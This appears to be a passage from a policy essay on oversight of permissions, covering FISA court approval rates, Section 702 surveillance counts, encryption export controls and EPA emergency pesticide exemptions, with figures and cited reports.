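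Both counts leave out the applications that agents never made. Suppose FBI agents want 400 orders and have good evidence for 300. If the judges are known to be strict, the agents apply only for those 300, and the court grants them all. If the judges are known to approve anything, the agents apply for all 400, and the court grants them all. The approval rate is 100% in both cases, but the second court has granted 100 orders that it should have refused.

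The FISA court's high approval rate is weak evidence that it is a rubber stamp. Critics often called it one after Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, because it had refused only about a dozen of nearly 34,000 applications since 1979. In a 2014 essay for the *Stanford Law Review*'s online edition, Conor Clarke replied that any court will have a very high approval rate if it hears only one side and that side applies often, puts a lot of resources into each case and knows what the judges want. Judges who hear ordinary wiretap applications also approve nearly all of them. The FISA court's presiding judge, Reggie Walton, told the Senate in 2013 that about 24% of applications over three months had changed substantively after the court's questions.

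Clarke's argument shows that a court with a high approval rate isn't necessarily a rubber stamp, but the rate doesn't prove that the court judges carefully either. To find out, someone has to compare approved applications with the facts.

### What the judges were not told

The Justice Department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, did this in 2019 for four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The FBI obtained its first order in October 2016 and renewed it three times, and a different judge signed each order. The inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions. For example, the FBI had not told the court that Page had been an approved contact of the CIA and had reported to it on some of his dealings with Russians. Its later renewal applications also left out that the main source behind a set of allegations against Page had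 cast doubt on them in an interview with agents. An FBI lawyer altered an email from the CIA so that it described Page as "not a source", and later pleaded guilty. The department eventually told the court that at least the last two orders had lacked sufficient evidence.

The judges could not have noticed these omissions by reading more carefully, because nobody at the hearing had both the missing facts and a reason to mention them.

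The Page case might not have been typical, since it was politically explosive and the FBI handled it in an unusual way. So the inspector general examined 29 other applications from eight FBI field offices and published the first results in March 2020. Agents are supposed to keep a file of documents supporting each factual statement in an application. The FBI could not find the file for four of the 29. In each of the other 25, the inspector general's staff found apparent errors or unsupported statements, about twenty per application on average. The Justice Department then reviewed the applications itself and told the court that, of roughly two hundred errors, only a handful were material.

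If the department's assessment is right, the typical application was careless but still justified. The court had no way to tell such an application from the ones about Page. The FBI and the Justice Department had run their own accuracy checks for years, but they told field offices in advance which applications they would check.

Criminal wiretaps have a partial safeguard against this. The judge hears only one side at first, but if the case goes to trial, the defense gets the application and has a strong reason to look for mistakes in it. Most people whom the government watches under FISA never learn of it. When prosecutors do use the evidence in court, a judge normally reviews the application in private. In 2014 a federal judge in Chicago ordered the government to show an application to a defendant's lawyers, apparently for the first time since Congress passed FISA in 1978, but an appeals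 court reversed the order.

### Adding a second voice or a second signature

Since 2015, Congress has required the FISA court to appoint an outside advocate, formally a friend of the court, when an application raises a new or significant question of law, unless the court finds that an appointment would not be appropriate. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*, the court's administrators must publish each year the name of each advocate and the number of times the court decided against appointing one. These advocates can improve the court's reading of the law, but they were little use against the errors in the Page applications, which were factual errors in what looked like routine requests.

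In 2020 the Senate voted 77 to 19 to give the advocates a bigger role in sensitive cases, including those that involve political or religious groups, but the bill never became law. In 2024 Congress instead told the court's presiding judge to designate lawyers who review each application to wiretap an American and give the judge a written analysis of its weaknesses. These lawyers look at the facts, which is an improvement, but they work from the government's papers and can't interview the source who changed his story. The usual objections to going further are delay and secrecy. Delay is a serious objection when agents are following someone who may be planning an attack. It is a much weaker objection for renewals, because by then the agents have been listening for months. Many of the Page errors also occurred in renewals.

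Britain adds a second decision-maker. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a government minister decides whether an interception warrant is necessary and proportionate, and then a senior judge serving as a Judicial Commissioner reviews that decision. The warrant normally needs approval from both, an arrangement known as the double lock. In urgent cases, the judge can review the decision after the warrant is issued.

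The refusal figures are similar to the American ones. According to the *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), judges at the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) considered 3,059 warrants for targeted interception and refused one. They refused eight of 3,036 warrants for hacking into devices, which ministers or senior police officers issue. Across all the powers they oversee, they refused 13 applications and asked for more information in 93 cases, most of which they then approved. In its *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner's 2023 Annual Report*, IPCO attributed the low number of refusals to the care that public authorities take in preparing applications and the rigor of its judges, an argument with the same gap as Clarke's.

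IPCO's figures for a less intrusive power are more informative. Police who want to know whom a suspect called and when, but not what they said, generally apply to IPCO's trained staff instead of a judge. In 2024 the staff made 320,539 decisions. They rejected only 65 applications outright but sent back 29,129 (9%) for more work, most often because the applicant had not shown necessity. The number of outright rejections alone therefore understates how much checking the staff do.

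Canada also has a judge-like official, the intelligence commissioner, who reviews ministers' authorizations for the country's two main intelligence agencies. Each authorization covers broad activities, so it matters more than a single wiretap. In 2025 the commissioner received 14 authorizations, approved 13 and approved one in part (The Canadian Press, 2026). His decisions also put his concerns and the agencies' responses on the public record.

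A second signature does not solve the one-sided hearing, because the minister and the judge both rely on what the agency tells them. In July 2026 IPCO published an *Investigation into the provision of false evidence to the High Court*, about evidence that MI5, the domestic security service, had given to that court and to the tribunal that hears complaints about surveillance. The evidence was for lawsuits over one of MI5's agents, not for warrants, but the judges who review MI5's warrants also depend on it to tell the truth.

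Britain's real advantage is that IPCO, the office that approves warrants, also inspects how the agencies used their powers. It carried out 393 inspections in 2024, and the agencies report their own errors to it. The FISA court has no comparable team of inspectors. However, IPCO depends on the government for both access and money. In 2023 the Foreign Secretary refused to show the commissioner certain documents, which the government released only in September 2024. The Home Secretary, who signs many of the warrants, cut IPCO's budget by about 4% for 2025–26. To save money, IPCO has gone from 15 judges working 90 days a year to 13 working 80. At the 2024 volume, each judge would have to review about six interception and hacking warrants per working day, in addition to their other work.

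The evidence supports writing limits as numbers, deadlines and closed lists wherever possible, because officials can then loosen them only in the open. Where a test calls for judgment, someone with access to the facts should have the job of arguing against the application. Independent auditors should compare a random sample of approved applications with the underlying files, without warning the applicants. The licensing authority should publish how many applications it changed or sent back and how many applicants withdrew, because readers can't tell from a count of refusals whether anyone is checking.

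## Choosing between individual licences and blanket permission: foreign surveillance and encryption exports

The FISA court decides a few hundred individual applications a year. An authority that faces hundreds of thousands of cases has to hire far more people or approve whole classes of cases in advance.

### What each kind of permission costs and shows

*The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) offers American agencies a method for choosing between individual licences and blanket permission. Biber and Ruhl call an individual licence a "specific permit" and blanket permission a "general permit". An activity that needs a specific permit is forbidden until the agency approves it, while one under a general permit is allowed until the agency withdraws its approval. With a general permit, the agency can still attach conditions and single out a particular project for closer review, which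 it could not do if the activity were left out of the ban.

An agency that issues individual licences can start quickly, but then it has to assess every application and defend every decision. An agency that writes a blanket permission has to judge the harm of the whole class first, usually after publishing a proposal and taking comments, but each additional user then adds almost no work. If reviewing one application takes an official ten hours and writing the blanket permission takes 5,000, individual licences take less work for fewer than 500 applications, but a hundred times as much for 50,000. Individual licensing also tends to protect the firms that were licensed first, because the paperwork costs a small firm about as much as it costs a large one, and renewal is easy for a firm that has done it before.

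An agency learns from applications for individual licences who is doing what and where, and it can add them up to estimate the total harm. If people can use a blanket permission without telling anyone, the agency loses this information and doesn't know whom to inspect. Some programs take a middle course called a notice of intent, in which the user describes the project to the agency and may go ahead unless the agency objects.

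Biber and Ruhl base the choice mainly on how much harm the activity could do and how much one case differs from the next.

| | Cases are much alike | Cases vary widely |
|---|---|---|
| **Low risk of harm** | Blanket permission | Something in between |
| **High risk of harm** | Something in between | Individual licences |

They then adjust for practical matters, such as the burden on small applicants and whether the agency needs new information. They advise against moving toward blanket permission based on one reason alone, especially political resistance to licensing.

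The risk has to be low for the class as a whole as well as for each case, and agencies can get this wrong. The Army Corps of Engineers, which licenses construction in rivers and wetlands, has used a blanket permission, or general permit, for utility lines that treats each water crossing as a separate small project. Legal Planet's *Of pipelines protests and general permits* (2016) argues that a general permit makes sense for a power line to a new subdivision with one pole in a wetland, but hardly for an oil pipeline hundreds of miles long. Sapp, Lipscomb and Burdette (2016), two of whom are lawyers at an environmental group, accept Biber and Ruhl's theory in *General Permits* but write that agencies such as the Corps often abuse general permits.

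### One yearly certification for 349,823 targets

FISA originally required the government to show probable cause for every target. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Bush administration thought this too burdensome and intercepted some international communications without going to the FISA court. The program became public in 2005, and the administration then asked for the court's approval, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). In January 2007 the court let the government decide for itself which people were probably linked to Al Qaeda. In May, when the government sought a renewal, the court insisted on making that decision itself for each target. The administration told Congress that individual orders took considerable resources and had opened an "intelligence gap". Congress passed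 a temporary law that August and Section 702 in July 2008.

Under Section 702, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence send the FISA court one or more certifications a year, each describing a category of information the government wants, such as intelligence on terrorism. They also submit written procedures for choosing targets, handling the targets' messages and later searching them. The court checks these procedures against the statute and the Constitution, considers how well the agencies followed the previous ones, and can approve the program for up to a year. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that collection has continued because of this yearly approval, even though the statute lapsed in June 2026.

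Analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI then choose the targets. For each email address or phone number, an analyst must write down facts suggesting that the user is a foreigner, is outside the United States and is likely to have, send or receive information in an approved category. The target need not be a spy or a suspect, so a foreign engineer who emails colleagues about a missile program could qualify. The government then orders an American company, such as an email provider, to hand over the messages. Each target still requires an individual decision, but the applicant's own staff make it, and Justice Department lawyers review the NSA's choices afterwards.

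In its first published count, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) reported 89,138 targets under a single court order in 2013. The number has since risen every year except 2020, reaching 291,824 in 2024 and 349,823 in 2025, according to ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). These figures somewhat overstate the number of people, because ODNI counts two addresses as two targets unless it knows that the same person uses both. The number of targets under individual orders fell from 1,144 in 2013 to 606 in 2025, when the Justice Department filed 254 applications.

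The present court could not review Section 702 targets one by one. At an hour each, the 2025 targets would occupy about 175 judges full time, and the court has eleven, who also hear ordinary federal cases. But the targets differ widely, from terrorists to trade officials. Defenders of the program reply that the Constitution generally doesn't protect foreigners abroad from American searches, so the harm that matters legally is the harm to Americans who write to them. The case for the program therefore depends heavily on how well its rules protect those Americans.

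The program's purposes have also widened. The court had approved categories for foreign governments, terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. In April 2024 Congress added the international drug trade to the statute's definition of foreign intelligence, and the government applied for a fourth category. The court refused in February 2025 because the procedures of the NSA and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) did not spell out the stricter test for information about Americans. It approved a corrected version seven weeks later. That refusal delayed a whole category of surveillance, which a judge cannot do by rejecting a single wiretap.

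Congress made this addition openly, so it was not drift. The same 2024 law extended the duty to help to almost any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. But it narrowed the program by banning the collection of messages that only mention a target.

### Searching for Americans in the collected messages

The government may not choose an American as a target. But if a target in Madrid exchanges emails with a cousin in Ohio, the government collects the cousin's emails to the target too. Before Congress renewed the law in 2024, it heard complaints about the lack of data on this incidental collection, according to the Congressional Research Service.

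Analysts can later search the messages for the cousin's name or email address without a warrant, if the search is reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence. Until 2024 the FBI could also search them for evidence of an ordinary crime. The FBI holds messages only from targets relevant to its own national security investigations, about 3% of all targets.

The table shows how many search terms for Americans the FBI used. Each year runs from December to November, a term that agents used repeatedly counts once, and "Americans" includes permanent residents and U.S. companies. The figures through 2022 come from ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* for 2022, and the later ones come from its report for 2025.

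| Year | Search terms for Americans | Changes to the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | From the summer, agents must choose to include Section 702 data, and lawyers must approve batches of 100 or more searches |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Yearly training; extra approval for searches about, for example, officials or journalists |
| 2023 | 57,094 | |
| 2024 | 5,518 | From April, the law requires a written reason and a supervisor's or lawyer's approval for each search |
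| 2025 | 7,413 | |

The number of searches had already fallen by 98% from its peak before Congress acted in 2024. That fall is partly misleading, because one investigation into foreign hackers accounted for about 1.9 million searches in 2021. But the number in 2022 was still 86% lower than in 2020. The change to the software probably caused much of the fall. Agents who searched the FBI's other databases had been searching Section 702 data by default, sometimes without realizing it. ODNI reports that the monthly average dropped substantially after the 2021 changes to the software and to the approval of batch searches.

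The figure for 2024 is too low by an unknown amount. According to the Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for limits on surveillance, Justice Department overseers learned in August 2024 that FBI agents had been using a filtering tool whose searches were not counted. Such tools let analysts pick out people who have communicated with a foreign target. Goitein (2026), who works at the center, told Congress that the rate of violations seemed to have fallen but that nobody knows the rate for searches made this way. The 98.9% compliance rate in ODNI's *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026) covers only searches that the FBI identified and the Justice Department reviewed. The American Prospect (2026) reports that in March 2026 the judge who renewed the program objected to filtering tools at agencies that hold the raw data.

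The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, believes that the stricter rules deter unnecessary searches but may also have made agents reluctant to run proper ones, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog.

Critics want a judge to approve searches for information about Americans, which would add an individual licence at the point where a blanket permission affects them most. A federal district court has held that the Constitution requires this, as the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* describes. The workload would be manageable, since reviewing the FBI's 7,413 search terms from 2025 at an hour each would occupy about four judges. The government replies that it only searches messages it already holds lawfully, and that agents search partly to find victims of foreign hackers, about whom they could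 never show probable cause. That is a good reason to exempt searches meant to protect someone, but the FBI counted only 786 of those in 2025, compared with 3,934 terms for people who were targets or subjects of its investigations.

### National security letters

The FBI can get some records without involving a court by sending a national security letter to a phone company, bank or credit agency. The recipient must hand over records such as lists of calls and account details, but not the contents of messages. An FBI official signs the letter after deciding that the records are relevant to a terrorism or counterintelligence investigation. This is a blanket permission under which the FBI itself judges whether each request meets the relevance test.

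In 2025 the FBI issued 8,865 national security letters containing 29,203 requests. The Justice Department counted 1,962 Americans whose records the FBI sought, excluding requests for basic subscriber details. Individual FISA orders targeted only 49 Americans that year. Collecting call records is less intrusive than listening to calls, but the records can still show whom someone knows and where they bank.

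The FBI used the letters much more after Congress loosened the test for issuing them. Before 2001 it needed specific facts linking the person to a foreign power. The Patriot Act required only that the records be relevant to an investigation, and it let the heads of field offices sign the letters. The Justice Department's inspector general later reported that requests had risen from about 8,500 in 2000 to more than 56,000 in 2004, and that agents had sometimes obtained phone records without a valid letter. The FBI issued 19,212 letters in 2013, according to SecurityWeek, and fewer than half as many in 2025. Use of a power that no judge checks can therefore fall, but the public can't tell whether the FBI became more careful or found other ways to get the records.

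### Encryption: an exception that absorbed the ban

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. For decades the United States kept encryption on its munitions list, along with missiles and tanks, and exporters of strong encryption needed individual licences from the State Department. The NSA advised on the applications and had an interest in the outcome, since it could not easily read foreign messages in strong encryption.

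An attacker can break encryption by trying every possible key, and each extra bit of key length doubles the number of keys to try. In 1992 the US government agreed to a quick export review for mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits, which allow about a trillion combinations. In 1995 a French researcher used idle computers to break a 40-bit message from the Netscape browser in eight days. American companies were selling strong versions at home and weak ones abroad, and foreign customers could buy from other suppliers. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries.

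In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's export controls. This loosened the controls only a little at first. For two years, companies could export 56-bit products under a blanket permission only if they promised to develop "key recovery", a way for the government to obtain customers' keys. Few customers wanted products with this feature. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation broke a 56-bit message in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. Later that year the administration dropped the key recovery requirement for 56-bit products and let companies export stronger ones to banks and some other industries.

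The government was also losing in court. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a graduate student, sued for the right to publish it. In 1999 a panel of appeals judges held that the licensing rules violated freedom of speech. The full court agreed to rehear the case, but the government changed the rules first. In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies export encryption of any strength to private customers in nearly every country after a single technical review. Companies could also sell retail products to foreign governments, and programmers could publish source code if they notified the government.

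The department has relaxed the conditions several times since. Companies now classify most products themselves and send the department a yearly list, which no longer has to include many consumer products. The strictest conditions apply to a smaller group of products, including high-capacity network equipment and tools for breaking encryption. Exporters of these products must submit technical details, usually wait thirty days and, for many sales, report twice a year. Selling some of them to governments outside a list of mostly allied countries still requires an individual licence. The blanket permission does not cover embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea, or buyers on the Entity List, which names foreign companies and people whom the department considers a security concern.

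This failed to achieve the purpose of the ban. Intelligence agencies lost access to messages they could once have read, though how much they lost is secret. Police have trouble too, as the wiretaps they could not decipher in 2025 show, but the export rules explain only part of that. American law never stopped Americans from using strong encryption at home, although the export rules discouraged companies from building it into products they wanted to sell worldwide.

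The better argument is that relaxing the encryption export ban was a sound correction. By then, determined foreign governments and criminals could get strong encryption elsewhere, while the ban left ordinary customers exposed to thieves. In 1996 a National Research Council committee that included a former attorney general and a former deputy director of the NSA concluded that the benefits of wider use of encryption outweighed the drawbacks. The weak keys also did damage long after the ban. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into falling back on old export-grade keys that programmers had never removed.

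Anyone could check the main arguments for the change by buying a foreign product or timing an attack on a short key, and the government announced each step and published the new rules. This is evidence against regulatory capture, even though software companies lobbied hard for the change. The government's worst mistake was probably to resist the change for several years after the evidence was clear.

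### Limits that work under a blanket permission

By 2000, when the US government refused an encryption export, the customer often just bought from a foreign company. Refusing to put someone under Section 702 surveillance still has an effect, because only the government can force American companies to hand over messages. Blanket permission was right for encryption because refusal no longer prevented the harm, but that argument doesn't apply to surveillance.

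Exporters also knew when officials had refused them and could complain or sue, whereas people under surveillance rarely find out about it. A criminal defendant can challenge the program after being notified that prosecutors plan to use evidence from Section 702, but prosecutors gave no such notices from 2023 to 2025.

Some limits have still worked. Officials can exclude a country or a named buyer without studying each sale. The FISA court got better rules for drug intelligence by refusing to approve that category until the government had corrected its procedures, and the FBI suspends an agent's access to the data after a violation. The opt-in setting seems to have prevented many searches with almost no downside. Counting is the weak point, because the filtering tool let agents run searches that were left out of the official total. Neither permission has an upper limit on its use. The number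 of Section 702 targets almost quadrupled in twelve years, and the law never required anyone to decide whether that was too many.

Blanket permission suits activities that do little total harm and vary little from case to case, or that people can easily do outside the authority's reach. If an authority uses it for something more dangerous because there are too many cases to review, it should still require individual approval for the most harmful uses. It should also exclude named users and destinations, record every use in a system that users can't bypass, and suspend the permission at a set volume until someone decides to extend it.

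## Providing for emergencies and incomplete evidence: pesticides

An authority may skip a full review because it has too many cases, or because the review would take too long. The EPA registers each pesticide for particular uses, so a manufacturer whose insecticide is registered for apples must file a new application, with data, before anyone may spray it on citrus. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Petition for Rulemaking to Limit Specific Emergency Exemptions for Pesticide Use* (2020), which draws on EPA figures, gives an average of 16 to 18 months for a decision on an additional food crop. The manufacturer must run its field trials before it applies, so the whole process takes too long to help a grower who finds a new pest in April.

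The EPA can act on less evidence in two ways. An emergency exemption lets people temporarily use a pesticide in a way the agency has not registered. A conditional registration lets a company sell a product while it finishes the required studies.

### The emergency route

Section 18 of FIFRA allows the EPA to exempt a state or federal agency from any part of the law if emergency conditions require it. Growers and manufacturers can't apply themselves, so growers and university advisers usually take the problem to the state's agriculture department, which applies to the EPA. The EPA's *Pesticide Emergency Exemptions* describes four types of exemption.

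| Type | Purpose | Longest duration |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | Prevent a significant economic loss, or a significant risk to wildlife or the environment | One year |
| Quarantine | Keep out or contain an invasive pest | Three years |
| Public health | Control a pest that endangers people | One year |
| Crisis | Any of these, when there is no time to apply | 15 days, or until the EPA decides on a full application if the state files one |

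Most requests are for specific exemptions. *EPA's Repeat Emergency Exemptions May Provide Potential for Abuse* (Guerrero, 1991), testimony to Congress on behalf of the GAO, reports the estimate of the EPA official in charge that over 90% of these requests cited economic loss. The EPA then called a loss significant if it pushed a grower's profits outside the range of the previous five years. Since 2006 the regulations have instead required that the pest threaten to reduce yield by at least 20%, gross revenue by at least 20%, or net revenue by at least 50%.

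Suppose a strawberry farm takes in $1 million a year and spends $800,000. A pest destroys 12% of the crop, and the farm spends an extra $30,000 on registered products that only partly work. The total loss is $150,000, or 15% of gross revenue, so the farm misses the first two thresholds. But the loss is 75% of the farm's usual net revenue of $200,000, so it meets the third. A bad year is therefore more likely to count as an emergency for a crop that normally has a thin profit margin.

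EPA staff check whether the emergency is real, assess the risks to consumers, workers and wildlife, and set a temporary limit on residues in food. They can work quickly because most of these chemicals are already registered for another use. In February 2026, however, Arkansas and Missouri asked to use tetflupyrolimet, an unregistered rice herbicide, and health and environmental groups objected (Bloomberg Government, *EPA Urged to Block Pesticide Over 'Forever Chemical' Concerns*, 2026).

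The EPA had promised Congress that it would decide emergency exemption requests in an average of 45 days, but its staff told auditors that they aimed to decide within 50, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Measures and Management Controls Needed to Improve EPA's Pesticide Emergency Exemption Process* (2018). The average in the 2016 fiscal year was 48 days. The target is now 45 days, and a crisis request typically takes two or three, according to the agency's yearly letter to the states, *Emergency Exemptions and State Registrations* (Gaines, 2025). In 1991 a state could declare a crisis exemption without asking the EPA, which could only revoke it later. Now the EPA must first confirm that it has no objection, and a state can't use the crisis route for a new active ingredient or for a pesticide's first use on food.

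Afterwards the state must report the acres treated, the quantity used, how well the pesticide worked and any unexpected harm. The report is due within six months of the exemption's end, or within three months of the last treatment if the state used only a crisis exemption. A late report can delay the next exemption. The states enforce the conditions, and the EPA does not usually check.

### Emergencies that came back every year

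The regulations define an emergency as an "urgent, non-routine" situation. When the EPA issued them in 1986, it explained in the preamble that a chronic problem does not fit that description. The preamble is not binding, so the agency could still treat a pest problem in its eighth year as non-routine.

Congress's auditors objected repeatedly. In 1978 the GAO found that the EPA was granting emergency exemptions for continuing, predictable outbreaks. In 1981 it examined 167 exemptions chosen at random and found that the EPA had approved 45 of them for at least two years in a row and 15 for at least three. In 1991 Guerrero reported that the EPA had received 66 requests in the previous fiscal year for uses already exempted for more than three years, and had denied one of them.

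The total number of exemptions rose from 149 in 1978 to 698 in 1982, then fell to 143 in 1985. The EPA said the peak occurred because companies had supplied invalid test data for many chemicals, which delayed their registration until valid data arrived. States asked for emergency exemptions in the meantime. Delays in normal registration can therefore increase the number of emergency exemptions even when farmers have no more pests than usual.

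An agency can keep threatening to end an exemption without doing it, as happened with DCNA, a fungicide that protects peanut plants from a blight that attacks their roots. Virginia first asked for an exemption in 1977 and Oklahoma in 1978, when the two states could have lost more than $12 million.

| Year | Decision on DCNA for peanuts | The EPA's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| First six years | Granted | Heavy losses without it |
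| 1984 | Warning | The head of the pesticide office thought another exemption "very doubtful" because the problem was chronic and key tests were missing |
| 1985 | Denied to Oklahoma | Growers could use Rovral, a registered product, but did not want to pay more for it |
| 1986 | Granted | Rovral did not work well enough alone; no further exemptions without the key tests |
| 1987 | Denied, then granted | The second decision used no new information |
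| 1988, 1989 | Granted | The manufacturer had to make progress, which the EPA did not define |
| 1990 | Granted to Oklahoma and Texas | The manufacturer was not making a "good faith" effort, but growers would lose too much |

The tests missing in 1987 included a cancer study in mice, and the EPA's own health scientists had concluded that the data did not support the use. By October 1992, a House subcommittee had counted fourteen years of emergency use of the pesticide, which was sold as Botran.

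Each year the EPA weighed the large losses peanut growers faced that season against a risk that nobody had measured, and each time it gave the losses more weight. The manufacturer had little reason to finish its tests while farmers could buy the product anyway. Rovral's maker, which had paid for a registration, had to compete with a product whose maker had not. The exemptions also made later requests harder to judge, because after several years of treatment there were no recent figures for untreated peanuts and the EPA's economists used old ones.

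There was already a rule against this. If a manufacturer has not filed a complete application for registration after three years of exemptions, the EPA presumes that it isn't making reasonable progress. The period is five years for uses supported by IR-4, a publicly funded program that produces data for small crops. But the EPA only has to give progress "due consideration", so it can approve a request even if it finds that the manufacturer hasn't made reasonable progress. The EPA had also never defined a complete application.

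The House subcommittee asked for an absolute limit in 1992, but the EPA eventually made renewal easier. In 2004 it proposed to let states renew a specific exemption by certifying that the emergency continued and relying on the previous year's evidence, for at most three years. Grower groups, state agencies and manufacturers objected to the three-year limit, and the EPA dropped it from the final rule in 2006.

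### What the 2018 audit found

The EPA's inspector general counted 1,104 applications between January 2010 and early September 2017, or about 144 a year. All but 71 came from states. The only official measure of the program's performance was how long a decision took.

State agencies told the EPA how many acres they wanted to treat and later how many they had treated. The EPA's public database included the chemical, the pest and the dates, but not the acres, so readers could not tell an exemption for 1,000 acres from one for a million. Staff argued that the falling number of applications showed that the program was working. The auditors replied that a count of applications does not measure harm or benefit. They also found that the office's written procedures had been in draft for ten years, and that a checklist had "to be announced" in place of several steps. The audit shows that the EPA could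 not tell whether exemptions did damage. The auditors did not review the science or the individual decisions, so they did not establish whether any exemption had.

The EPA at first rejected measuring outcomes as neither appropriate nor feasible, because every exemption already has to meet the safety standard for registrations. After the auditors published their final report that September, the EPA's *Response to Report entitled "Measures and Management Controls Needed"* (2018) promised an outcome measure and public acreage figures by June 2020. One measure it suggested was the number of exempted uses that go on to full registration, which would have helped to distinguish real emergencies from permanent needs.

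Acreage matters because exemptions can cover chemicals such as sulfoxaflor, an insecticide that is highly toxic to bees. The first exemptions, in 2012, were for cotton in four states, according to the fact-checking site Snopes (2019). In 2015 a federal appeals court struck down the product's registration because the EPA had too little evidence on bees. The EPA registered it again in 2016 but left out cotton and sorghum, which attract bees. States kept getting emergency exemptions for both crops, so for three seasons the emergency route allowed uses that the EPA had left out of the registration. The Center for Biological Diversity's *EPA Watchdog* (2018) reports 78 exemptions by 2017, covering more than 17.5 million acres. The Center campaigns against these pesticides, and its figure is for acres approved. The EPA noted that states had not used all the acres they applied for. In June 2019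 the agency reissued exemptions for cotton in 12 states and sorghum in 14, according to its *Statement on Sulfoxaflor Section 18 Emergency Exemptions* (2019). A month later it registered sulfoxaflor for both crops.

### A long emergency in Florida

Citrus greening is an incurable bacterial disease spread by a small insect called the Asian citrus psyllid. The inspector general cited a 2012 University of Florida estimate that about 80% of the state's citrus trees had the disease, costing growers $331 million a year. Clothianidin, a neonicotinoid insecticide, kills the psyllid.

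In April 2014 Florida's agriculture commissioner declared a crisis exemption for clothianidin on fruit-bearing trees until the EPA could rule on a full request, according to AgroPages' *Florida issues crisis exemption for citrus psyllid insecticide* (2014). The EPA granted an exemption, and in February 2015 its *Clothianidin; Pesticide Tolerances for Emergency Exemptions* (2015) set a temporary residue limit for citrus fruit. By mid-2019 the Center for Biological Diversity had counted at least seven years of clothianidin exemptions for the state.

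In December 2023 Florida was asking to treat up to 125,376 acres of trees three to five years old, according to the EPA's *Clothianidin; Receipt of Application for Emergency Exemption, Solicitation of Public Comment*. The EPA has to invite comments on a use that states have requested this often. It received two, one from an advocacy group opposing the request and one from a federal body supporting it. In April 2024 the EPA approved 75,000 acres for a year, and Florida then asked for the same acreage again. According to the EPA's 2025 notice of that request, nobody had filed a complete application for registration, more than a decade after the crisis declaration.

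The disease is as serious as Florida claims, and it was an emergency when it arrived. But it is now a permanent problem for orange growers there, and normal registration is meant for permanent problems. The cut from 125,376 acres to 75,000 is the best sign of restraint in the case.

The program as a whole seems to have shrunk. The EPA's *Pesticide Emergency Exemptions; Agency Decisions and State and Federal Agency Crisis Declarations* (2024) lists eight exemptions for the six months to March 2024, the largest for a bactericide on up to 102,143 acres of California almonds. The EPA's next notice under that title, for the six months to September, lists one refusal and at least eight more exemptions, including one for up to 250,000 acres of Arkansas rice. The yearly total is therefore probably well below the about 140 applications that were normal in the 2010s.

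### Why growers want the exception

Growers first argue that new pests don't leave after a year. The Center for Biological Diversity found that all 170 exemptions for the insecticide bifenthrin between 2010 and mid-2019, and 116 of the 118 for dinotefuran, belonged to "emergencies" lasting at least three years. Orchards in the mid-Atlantic states needed both against the brown marmorated stink bug, an Asian insect that began ruining their fruit around 2010 and has stayed. A pest like that is clearly an emergency in its first year and clearly no longer one by its tenth, but no particular year marks the change.

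The second argument is that some crops are too small a market to interest a manufacturer. A company has to pay for safety and residue studies on each crop, and pesticide sales for mushrooms or ginseng may never cover the cost. When a company voluntarily dropped a registered fungicide for mushrooms, growers in California and Pennsylvania faced losing 30 to 40% of their yields. A rule that demands progress towards registration penalizes these growers for the manufacturer's decision.

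Growers also complain that registration is slow. Messina (2025), who directs the EPA's pesticide office, reported that 14,037 actions of the kinds exempt from registration fees were pending on October 1, 2024, and that 12,962 of them were past due. This is only indirect evidence for the growers' complaint, because these actions are mostly smaller changes and don't include applications to add a crop, which carry fees and deadlines.

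The Center for Biological Diversity petitioned the EPA in February 2020 to limit specific exemptions to two years in any ten and to abolish the short renewal form. Its best argument was that an average registration decision takes 16 to 18 months, so a company that applied at the start of an emergency could have its registration before the two years ran out. However, the 16 to 18 months begin only once the company has the data. A two-year limit would be fair to a large company with a product for cotton, but could leave a ginseng grower with no product to use.

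The EPA has not adopted the limit. In a December 2025 letter, Gaines still recommended the renewal form to states as an effective way to streamline applications. He also dropped the advice to put expiry dates on most "special local need" registrations, which states issue for extra uses of registered pesticides, because tracking the dates was too much work for the EPA. The agency does limit how many states can issue the same registration. Once 15 have done so, it generally disapproves any more, on the ground that the need is no longer local. Numerical limits have also held for the fumigant methyl bromide, whose exemptions shrank under yearly treaty caps.

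An agency can seek emergency and normal approval for a pesticide at the same time. The New World screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat the flesh of living animals, was spreading north through Mexico, and the Department of Agriculture wanted to release sterile males of a genetically engineered strain. It applied for a quarantine exemption and a full registration, both on January 30, 2026, according to the Federal Register (2026). The EPA waived public comment on the emergency request because time was short, but took comments on the registration, which covers the same use.

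### Banned pesticides in Europe and Britain

European governments have used emergency permissions for chemicals that the European Union had expressly banned. Under Article 53 of the EU's 2009 pesticide regulation, a member state may allow an unauthorized product for up to 120 days if no other reasonable means would contain a danger to crops. The state decides alone and then informs the other states and the European Commission.

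In 2018 the EU banned all outdoor use of three neonicotinoids, including clothianidin, because of the risk to bees. Sugar beet growers had relied on them as a seed coating against aphids, which spread a group of diseases called virus yellows. Farmers sow beet once a year, so a 120-day permission that starts before sowing covers a whole year's use, and the government can issue another the following spring. For this crop, the limit therefore has the same effect as the American one, though it looks far stricter.

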